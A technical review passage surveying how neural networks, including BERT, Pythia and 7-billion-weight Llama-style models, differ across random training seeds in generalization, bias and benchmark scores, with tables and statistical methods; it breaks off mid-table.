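Runs that scored higher on long strings tended to score lower on repeated symbols, with a correlation of −0.71 across the 50 runs. The run with the highest score on long strings had the lowest score on repeated symbols, while the run with the lowest score on long strings got 98.55% on repeated symbols. These differences remained even though Weber and colleagues had already tuned the training settings for performance on unfamiliar strings, averaged over several seeds.

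*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) compared several network designs trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?". The training data fit two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("can") to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. The two rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle". The main-verb rule gives the correct question, "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?". The training data included no questions of this type.

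The experiments used three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time. These were simple recurrent networks and two more elaborate designs, the GRU and the LSTM. Each was tested with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at earlier words while it writes its answer. Each of the six resulting designs was trained 100 times on each of two artificial fragments of English, for 1,200 runs in total. All the designs except the simple network without attention got over 94% of familiar sentences exactly right. On the unfamiliar questions, even the best design rarely produced the whole question correctly, so the comparison uses only the first word, which identifies the auxiliary the network moved.

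The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most LSTM runs did the same, but one LSTM with attention followed the main-verb rule almost perfectly. The GRU with attention was the only design with a strong preference for the main verb's auxiliary, though its runs still varied. The simple networks had no clear preference and often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the sentence.

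Network design therefore affects both which rule training favours and how reliably runs learn it. The training data also had an effect. One of the two fragments gave an extra clue to sentence structure, because the auxiliary agreed with its subject ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"). All six designs chose the main verb's auxiliary more often when trained on that fragment.

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, looked for solutions that training finds only rarely. They trained 50,000 copies of a small LSTM on eight lookup tables, each of which maps each three-bit string to another, and on the 64 ways of applying one table and then another. For each of the 64 combinations, they kept two of the eight inputs out of training. A network that had learned to apply the tables in turn could work out the answers for those inputs.

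Most copies learned the examples they had seen, but they averaged only 19.6% on those left out of training. About 2% of the copies scored above 80%, and 0.75% (roughly 375) scored above 90%. At that rate, a researcher who trained 50 copies would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none above 90%. A small network can represent the right solution, since a similar one got 96% of all cases right when Liška and colleagues trained its internal units to carry out the steps directly.

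They also trained 1,000 more times from the starting weights of one of the most successful runs, and 1,000 more times from those of one of the worst. The two sets of runs succeeded about equally often. The order of the examples and weight updates, rather than the starting weights, determined which runs found the rule.

### Vision, medicine and language

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger systems, some of them designed for real use. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single set of pretrained weights. The unfamiliar test sets were ImageNet-C, which contains distorted copies of the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

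| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied over 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet it varied only about twice as much, which is in line with Jordan's results. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues also checked how much accuracy would vary if errors were distributed among the runs at random, and found that chance could explain the variation on ordinary photographs but not on ObjectNet.

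Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of ObjectNet. Much of that increase reflects the difficulty of ObjectNet, since disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate on both tests. For BiT on ordinary photographs, the ratio is a little under one half, similar to the ratio for the BERT copies. The BiT and BERT copies started from shared pretrained weights, but the ResNet-50 copies did not. This fits the idea that a shared starting point leads to shared errors, although BiT also differs from ResNet-50 in size and training data.

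The medical evidence is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random initialization. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain this in three of the four skin types tested, and the evidence for the fourth was modest (p = 0.03).

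D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a large BERT with nearly equal test scores can differ widely in how much they rely on stereotypes about gender and work. They made 100 copies by fine-tuning each of five pretraining runs 20 times, so the copies differed in pretraining seed as well as fine-tuning seed. The first task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the copies' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. D'Amour and colleagues then compared each copy's ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings for the same sentences about a man. They did this for many professions and measured how well the differences correlated with the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy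 was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Whether a run's advantage carries over to new data depends on the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares runs by how often small changes to an input provably leave the network's answer unchanged. The correlation between runs' scores on one test set and their scores on another was at least 96.6% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for a dataset called Mars Frost.

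### Outcomes that split into two groups

Researchers have long argued about abilities that seem to appear suddenly once a language model reaches a certain size. Most plots of these jumps use a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how the spread of outcomes changes as networks grow, training up to hundreds of networks at each size. The networks often fell into two groups, one that had the ability and one that did not.

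In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. All the one-layer networks failed the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy on familiar lengths. Once the networks were large enough, the runs split abruptly into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size could see a sudden jump in accuracy because the run at one size fell in the failing group and the run at the next size fell in the successful group.

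The scoring method could have produced this pattern. A sum counts as wrong if any digit is wrong, so a small difference between runs can look like the difference between success and failure. To check this, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly, and the runs still formed two groups.

They also returned to the question-forming task, using transformers and 80 seeds for each setup. As in the 2018 study, all the training questions fit both rules, but some of the other training sentences gave hints about sentence structure. A network that always moves the main verb's auxiliary scores 100% on the unfamiliar questions, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the main-verb rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks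 applied a rule more consistently, but different seeds led to opposite rules, with most networks scoring 100% and some scoring 0%. Raising the share of sentences that favoured the main-verb rule made networks more likely to learn it, but even when all of the other sentences favoured it, some runs learned the other rule.

The clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger describe would look like this. The BERT copies were less clear-cut. Even the best scored only 55% on examples where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails, so none had fully given it up.

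Zhao and colleagues' largest models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Because pretraining either model 80 times would have cost too much, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. All 80 copies of the larger model did so at 10%. The distribution of loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across runs.

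The two groups at 10% differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format, which is very different from having different goals. The copies also shared almost all of their pretrained weights. The experiment shows that a two-way split can occur in a real pretrained model, but not how often full pretraining runs would split or whether much larger models would.

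### Why the spread appears where the data leave the answer open

A simple model of an epidemic, which D'Amour and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how training can fit the data and still leave the answer elsewhere undecided. The number of infected people $I$ changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \Big(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\Big)\, I$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the whole population, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data reveal that rate but not the two separate values. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, and their early curves are the same. At the peak, however, about 30%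 of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second.

Gradient descent adjusts $\beta$ and $D$ until the growth rate fits. The gradient is then zero, so $D$ stops changing even if it is far from its true value. D'Amour and colleagues tried different starting values of $D$ and found that the result depended on them. Data from later in the epidemic would identify the correct values, because the curve bends at a different point for each pair.

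Something similar happens in the larger experiments. Every copy of BERT learns from MNLI to handle ordinary sentence pairs, but MNLI apparently contains too few examples where lexical overlap is misleading, so the training data doesn't determine how the copies handle swapped subjects and objects. Weber and colleagues' training strings don't determine what a model should do after the tenth symbol.

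On ordinary test data, the runs' total scores stay close because, as Jordan found, their errors on different inputs are almost independent. On an unfamiliar test, a single rule can decide the answers to a whole class of inputs, so a run's errors occur together. On HANS sentence pairs that swap subject and object, for example, the runs averaged 19% accuracy. If their errors on different pairs were independent, the standard deviation across runs would be at most 4 points on a test of 100 or more such pairs, but it was 17.

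Scores on ordinary tests can also vary widely between runs when training is unstable, as with the larger BERT in Jordan's experiments. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) gives an example from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The scores of three runs of one setup had a standard deviation of 10.9 points on the same 111 test cases, and some training methods collapsed on a third to two-fifths of seeds. Those fractions are rough because they come from only a handful of runs.

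As in the stars and moons example, all the copies may make the same choice even where the data leave it open. This happened with the BERT copies on passives and with the GRUs without attention on questions. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that different starting weights don't always produce significantly different models, and they developed a way to force the models apart. They train several networks together and add a penalty to the loss for each pair:

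$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ describes how a network's output responds to small changes in the input $x$. The penalty is zero when the two networks respond to unrelated changes, so it pushes them to rely on different features. Another penalty keeps those features within the range of variation found in natural images.

On a visual question-answering task, this produced three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image. Solutions that ordinary training doesn't find can therefore fit the data as well as the ones it does, so the variation between seeds is a minimum estimate of how much models that fit the data equally well can differ.

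## Language models pretrained many times from scratch

McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT all started from the same published pretrained weights, and Zhao and colleagues' Qwen copies kept almost all of their pretrained weights. Any effect of chance during pretraining would therefore have been the same for every copy within each study. Measuring that effect requires repeating pretraining, which takes a lot of computation even for small models. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times. They estimated that each run took about 1,728 chip-hours on Google's TPUs, or four and a half days on 16 chips.

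### Three public suites

Sellam and colleagues published all 25 BERT models so that others could study or fine-tune them without paying for the training. The seeds set the starting weights and the order of the training text, which came from books and the English Wikipedia. In the same year, Stanford researchers released repeated runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The newest suite, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), adds nine seeds at each of the five smallest sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI had trained once at each size. BERT learns to fill in hidden words in a passage, while GPT-2 and Pythia learn to predict the next token, as the models behind chatbots do.

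| Suite | Sizes (number of weights) | Runs | Copies saved during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | one size, with 12 layers | 25 | 28 for each of five runs |
| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | 124 million and 355 million | 10 in all | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 at each size | 154 per run |

The 45 new Pythia runs come with about 7,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The checkpoints are from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each run trains on the Pile, a collection of English text with about 300 billion tokens, at roughly two million tokens per step.

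In EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, a new seed changes the training sequences as well as their order. The training software shuffles whole documents, joins them and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length. Two seeds see the same documents but almost never the same sequence, because the cuts fall in different places. The seed also sets the starting weights, so a difference between two ordinary runs could come from the data or the starting weights. The release page lists six extra models with 160 million weights that separate the two. Three differ from the original run only in their data, and three only in their starting weights.

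### Gender bias across 25 BERTs

Most of the thousands of papers about BERT examined a single set of weights. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new models from scratch to separate the properties of those weights from the properties of the training procedure. When they fine-tuned the new models on standard language tests, the original BERT usually scored within their range. However, it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. These two differences may not come from the random seed, because the original training text is no longer available and the new training procedure differs in a few details.

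Sellam and colleagues' main case study measures gender bias. The test has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, and a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers froze each BERT's weights and trained five small classifiers on top, each with a different seed. They measured accuracy and, like D'Amour and colleagues, the correlation between a model's gender preferences across occupations and the real share of women in each.

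Accuracy was nearly the same for all the pretraining seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7. Some of this variation comes from the classifier seeds, though Sellam and colleagues found that pretraining itself also contributed a lot. The stereotype tests by D'Amour and colleagues used copies from only five pretraining runs. The effect of the pretraining seed is much easier to see with 25 runs.

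The variation between runs makes it hard to judge whether a fix for gender bias works. Sellam and colleagues continued each model's pretraining for 50,000 steps on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A laboratory that compared an untreated model at 0.1 with an unrelated treated model at 0.4 would conclude that the treatment had made the bias worse. Comparing each treated model with the untreated model it came from avoids this problem, and most of the 25 models improved by that measure.

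The Multi-Bootstrap attaches a margin of error to such comparisons. It draws 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, draws a new test set from the old one in the same way, and recalculates the average difference. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much the result depends on which seeds and test items happened to be available. One such comparison tests whether pretraining from scratch on the swapped text reduces bias further than the 50,000 extra steps do. The average correlation was lower with pretraining from scratch, at 0.19 against 0.26. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.13, which is weak evidence.

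That calculation also affects how to read the spread between seeds, because a model with a correlation of 0.7 on these 60 occupations might score differently on another 60. Van der Wal and colleagues ran three other gender tests on the Pythia seeds and attributed the large variance they saw to small or badly written tests rather than to real differences in bias. The MultiBERTs result is more reliable because it uses five classifiers for each pretraining seed, but the range of 0.1 to 0.7 probably overstates how much the models would differ on a larger test.

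### Ten Pythia runs with similar scores and different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues found little variation between seeds in ordinary abilities. They tested checkpoints from all 50 runs on eight sets of questions, covering school science, everyday physics, logic and the meaning of pronouns. Larger models did better. Models of the same size trained from different seeds improved at about the same time and reached similar final scores, with two exceptions among the 410-million-weight models. Some tests were too hard to be informative, because no model did better than guessing.

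They also used Cohen's kappa to compare which options the models chose, whereas the earlier examples compared only whether each model was right. Kappa between seeds rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. On a test with four options that models choose equally often, two unrelated models would agree on 25% of questions. A kappa of 0.5 is halfway from there to perfect agreement, or 62.5%, so two finished runs with almost the same score would choose different options on more than a third of the questions. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers.

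The early peak at 0.7 is probably an artefact. At step 1,000 the models are only beginning to give non-random answers, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they all start with the same wrong answer.

At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the kappa between a run's current and final answers was also about 0.5, so a run resembled its own finished version about as much as it resembled a different seed. The differences between runs' answers must therefore mostly settle later, at least on these tests.

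Van der Wal and colleagues tracked the weights by calculating 14 statistics for every checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights and how widely they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a small number of states, here five. They call the resulting sequence of states a training map. Stable runs pass through the five states in order and at similar times. Among the ten runs with 160 million weights, for example, the last change came around step 100,000, with a spread of only about 1,600 steps. The 410-million-weight runs were less regular, even excluding the two that went wrong.

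This regularity is compatible with the disagreement over individual answers, because models can learn the same things at the same stages of training and still get different questions wrong.

### The two outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, on the four tests where every model beat guessing. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model qualified. With 50 runs and four tests, this rule could pick out a few runs by chance. But these two were also the only runs whose training loss spiked suddenly, and the only ones whose training maps fell back to an earlier state.

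In the maps, both runs entered one of the middle states too early and never reached the state that normally follows it. Their weights left the usual sequence long before their test scores dropped. The drop coincided with a sharp fall in the variation among the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this to a known failure in which a model's internal representations degenerate.

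That suggests someone could spot a bad run early and stop it. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. For the 410-million-weight models, the prediction explained 99% of the variance between runs. When they learned the states from smaller models instead, it still explained 96% or 97% with models of 31, 70 or 160 million weights, but only 18% with the smallest model.

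These percentages are less impressive than they look. On the regression's standardised scale, seed 4 is at −2.80, seed 3 is at −0.57, and the other eight runs are between 0.29 and 0.49, so a method that only singled out seed 4 would explain about nine-tenths of the variance. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time stopping the run would save very little.

Both outliers belong to the largest size, but this is only weak evidence that bigger models are less stable. If two failures had struck at random among the 50 runs, both would have landed in the same size group about 18% of the time. Unlike the BERT copies that scored alike on MNLI but differently on HANS, the outliers are failed training runs that score worse on ordinary tests, and anyone who looked at their loss curves would notice them.

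### The four phases of agreement between seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the Pythia seeds more finely. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and they measured how far these probabilities differ from seed to seed. For a passage $s_{<t}$, meaning all the tokens before position $t$, they define

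$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two runs of the same setup with different seeds and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minus sign makes higher values mean closer agreement. Averaging over passages gives one number per model size and checkpoint. They used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at each of the five sizes, and 4,662 tokens of text held out from training.

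Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Chang, Tu and Bergen, had instead correlated predictions across seeds, for example by checking whether the tokens that are unlikely under one model are also unlikely under another. Fehlauer and colleagues give two cases where this misleads. Two untrained models both give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions are almost the same, but the small differences between tokens are noise and the correlation is near zero. Two models that predict only from word frequency, one more confidently than the other, would correlate almost perfectly while giving quite different probabilities.

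Agreement between seeds passed through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Hardly changes | Nothing yet; all tokens are about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | To use the context |
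| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | To use the context better |

The first three phases take up less than 2% of training. The models' loss falls steadily throughout, so in the third phase the seeds all get better while growing less alike. Suppose, for example, that the next word in some passage is "bank", and two models have learned only word frequencies, so both give "bank" 1%. Each has a loss of 4.6 on this word. Later one model gives "bank" 60% and "river" 30%, and the other gives the reverse. Their losses have dropped to 0.5 and 1.2, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to about 0.2. Seeds can diverge at this stage because there are many ways to start using context, whereas word frequencies have one right answer that any seed finds quickly.

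If every model learned the true probabilities perfectly, they would all make identical predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models began to converge in this way only after step 2,000, and that larger models converged faster. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens of shared text, the smallest models were about as far apart as they had been at step 0. They were already quite close by this measure at step 0, because untrained models all make nearly the same uninformed guess.

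The effect of size is in the direction that Eaton and colleagues' bound would suggest. Their theory ties disagreement to how much doubling a model's size reduces its loss, and that reduction is usually smaller for larger models. Nobody seems to have checked whether the bound explains these measurements.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest induction heads as a possible cause of the fourth phase. These parts of a transformer look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. The transition at step 2,000 coincides with a jump in a measure of this ability, which is how much better the model predicts a passage's 500th token when it sees the previous 400 tokens instead of 50. This timing is their only evidence, and the learning rate could also be the cause. According to van der Wal and colleagues, it peaks at about step 2,000 and then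 declines. In Johnson and Zhang's image classifiers, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training was enough to bring runs closer together. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the early rise in learning rate may distort their results. But they also note that the three smallest models share the same learning rates and differ in how closely their seeds agree, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

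The same phases appeared in broadly the same form when the measurement was repeated on BLiMP, a test in which the model must give more probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly came back together, but their first saved checkpoint is from step 20,000, too late to show anything like the two opening phases.

At 410 million weights, the largest size, seed 3 is one of the two outliers, and it appears in four of the ten possible pairs of the five seeds. The models of that size reconverged anyway, and the runs that aren't outliers presumably agree with each other more than the average suggests.

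### Common words converge and rare ones do not

The average does not show how differently frequent and rare tokens behave later in training. In the first two phases, all tokens behave alike because the models ignore context. After that, agreement on frequent tokens levels off at a fairly high value, while the seeds' predictions for rare tokens diverge until they are further apart than at the start of training.

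Seeds also agree more on function words, such as "the", "of" and "might", than on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. Nouns do worst, with seeds finishing training no closer on them than they began, or even further apart. Agreement on verbs mostly improves, though less for participles ("taken", "taking") than for simple forms. Because function words are also common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size. The main results held, and frequency remained an important factor in its own right.

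The tokens with the least divergence include word endings that the preceding letters almost determine, such as "ptions" (0.01) and "ied" (0.04). Tokens in the middle of the ranking have values around 0.41, and those near the top include fragments of names and capitalised text, such as "Ed" (1.57) and "LEY" (2.87). Tokens that a finished model predicts with near certainty also show strong agreement, but otherwise a token's predictability makes little difference to its divergence.

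This is close to what D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification would predict. The training text contains thousands of examples of "the" but few of any particular rare noun, so the seeds have more freedom to differ on rare nouns. However, the sample is only a few thousand tokens, which can't contain many rare words. The result also doesn't show whether the seeds differ in some general way or have just learned different bits of vocabulary. Two models that had each learned a different obscure surname would register as divergent, though few people would call that a difference in character.

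### A billion weights and above

The largest models in the public suites have 410 million weights. Evidence from larger models comes mostly from papers on other topics, in which a run or two were repeated to check how reliable the papers' own comparisons were.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted to compare network designs by pretraining models of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. He found that changing the starting weights or the order of the data could move a model's accuracy by 2 to 4%, which is at least as much as the improvements designers typically report at this scale. He therefore did much of his comparison on artificial tasks with unlimited clean data. Even there, he put little emphasis on results for inputs longer than those in training, because they are often sensitive to the seed and the order of training. Weber and colleagues saw the same sensitivity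 in their symbol-rewriting networks.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps on sequences of matching brackets, then pretrained them normally on 21 billion tokens. Averaged over ten benchmarks and four mixtures of training text, these models scored higher than models without the bracket warm-up, by 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Control models that spent the same 500 steps on ordinary text ended within 0.4 points of the models without any warm-up.

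Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one comparison with different seeds, using three seeds for models with 3 billion weights trained on a single mixture of text. Every other result, including those at 7 billion weights, comes from a single run per setup. The margins they report in the main comparison reflect how a score fluctuates between checkpoints of the same run, which can be much less than it varies between seeds. The best evidence that the gain is real is that it reached at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of model size and text mixture.

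Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test at this scale in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights and the design of Meta's Llama 2 on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The table shows the final scores on ten benchmarks. The last column, which is not from their paper, applies the coin-tossing argument from Jordan's experiment. It gives the largest standard deviation possible if the seeds were equally good and their errors on different questions were independent, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an average score $p$ on $n$ questions.

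| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation across 10 seeds (points) | Most that independent errors allow (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| GSM8k (word problems) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
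| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 46.7 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, choosing by text instead of letter | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Most of the variation between seeds is related to the length of the test. On the two large benchmarks where the models clearly had some ability, the ten seeds scored almost identically. On eight of the ten lines, luck alone could produce the spread, so there is no sign that some starting weights lead to better models. This check is crude because luck would produce less spread wherever the models tend to miss the same questions, and calculating the true limit would require their individual answers.

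The models scored at about the level of guessing on AGIEval and ordinary MMLU, the two lines above the limit. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the small excess on AGIEval may be due to chance. The excess on MMLU is larger. A model that has not learned the format could produce it by favouring one answer letter throughout, because its errors would then be correlated. When Madaan and colleagues had the models compare the text of the answers instead of the letters, the average rose by more than 11 points and the spread fell to a quarter of its previous size.

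They then trained one larger model, with 13 billion weights, and its score on ordinary MMLU jumped suddenly after about 800 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues had found that some copies of a small Qwen model learned the multiple-choice format and others did not. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs ended long before any such jump, so they provide no evidence on whether models with 7 billion weights and different seeds would jump at the same point in training.

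The swings of 2 to 4% that Allen-Zhu reports fit these figures. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is typically about three standard deviations, which would be 2.7 points on ARC-C and 0.4 on HellaSwag. How sensitive a billion-weight model appears to its seed therefore depends a good deal on the benchmark.

Holding the data order fixed probably removed less variation than one might expect, since Summers and Dinneen got the usual amount by minimally changing one weight. A bigger limitation of the 7-billion-weight result is that Madaan and colleagues compared total scores, and the Pythia runs often disagreed on individual questions even when their totals were similar. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints from the 7-billion-weight runs are not public, so outsiders can't compare the answers.

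### What so few runs can rule out

Ten runs are enough to estimate the ordinary spread but far too few to find unusual outcomes. A behaviour that appears in none of ten runs could still occur in up to 26% of all runs, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 11% for the 25 runs in MultiBERTs and 63% for the three by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Liška and colleagues needed thousands of runs to measure how often their network found the general rule, which was less than 1% of the time, and nobody will pretrain a large language model that many times. The failure rate at 410 million weights is just as uncertain, since two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

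The models are also small and trained on little data by current standards. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite pretraining runs of tens of trillions of tokens, compared with 300 billion for a Pythia run and 210 billion for Madaan and colleagues' models. If the trend in Fehlauer and colleagues' data continues, larger models should agree more closely. But their largest model has 410 million weights, and extending the trend to models thousands of times that size is a guess.

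Apart from the work on gender bias, researchers have mostly compared these runs on standard benchmarks and held-out text of the same kind as the training data. The runs looked alike on these tests, but so did the fine-tuned BERT copies, which differed on HANS. Comparing many separately pretrained billion-weight models on a test like HANS would be more informative about path dependence than more benchmark scores.

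Finally, these models had only been pretrained, so their results don't show how later training affects the differences between seeds. AI assistants are also fine-tuned on example conversations and trained with reinforcement learning, stages in which developers deliberately shape how the model behaves and what it tries to do. Those stages might erase the small differences caused by pretraining seeds, or they might amplify them, as fine-tuning on MNLI did with the random choices in its own short run.

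## Experiments that separate the sources of variation

Many studies of repeated training, like the ordinary Pythia runs, use one seed for several sources of randomness. For example, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. Two runs gave the same answer to 95% of the items on one task but only 72% on another. Each seed controlled all the randomness in fine-tuning, so these figures measure only the total variation. To separate the sources of variation, researchers give each source of randomness its own seed.

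### Crossed designs

The simplest approach is to fix every seed but one. If 100 runs share a data order and differ only in their starting weights, the weights must be the cause of any difference between them. This doesn't reveal how the sources work together, however. A crossed design trains a run for every combination of seeds, so 25 seeds for the starting weights and 25 for the data order give a grid of 625 runs. The score of the run in row $i$ and column $j$ has four parts:

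$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $a_i$ is how far the runs with starting weights $i$ are above or below it on average, and $b_j$ is the same for data order $j$. The remainder, $c_{ij}$, belongs to that particular combination, and statisticians call it the interaction. The variance of the grid is the sum of the variances of these parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_a + V_b + V_c$$

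Suppose we train a network from two sets of starting weights, each with the same two data orders. If one set of weights scores 90 with both orders and the other scores 80 with both, the weights explain all the variation. If instead one set scores 90 with the first order and 80 with the second, and the other set scores the reverse, both sets average 85 and so do both orders. All the variation then comes from the interaction between weights and order.

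An experiment that varies only the data order measures $V_b + V_c$, and one that varies only the starting weights measures $V_a + V_c$, so both include the interaction $V_c$. In the example where every average is 85, each experiment would show the full spread, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that either source alone accounts for all of it.

### Starting weights against data order in fine-tuning

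Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, filled grids of this kind for the large version of BERT, using 25 × 25 seeds on each of three small tasks and 15 × 15 on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the 2,048 weights in the final layer, about 0.0006% of the total, started at random values. The table gives the standard deviation of the score, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

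| Task | Starting weights fixed, data order varied | Data order fixed, starting weights varied | Both varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
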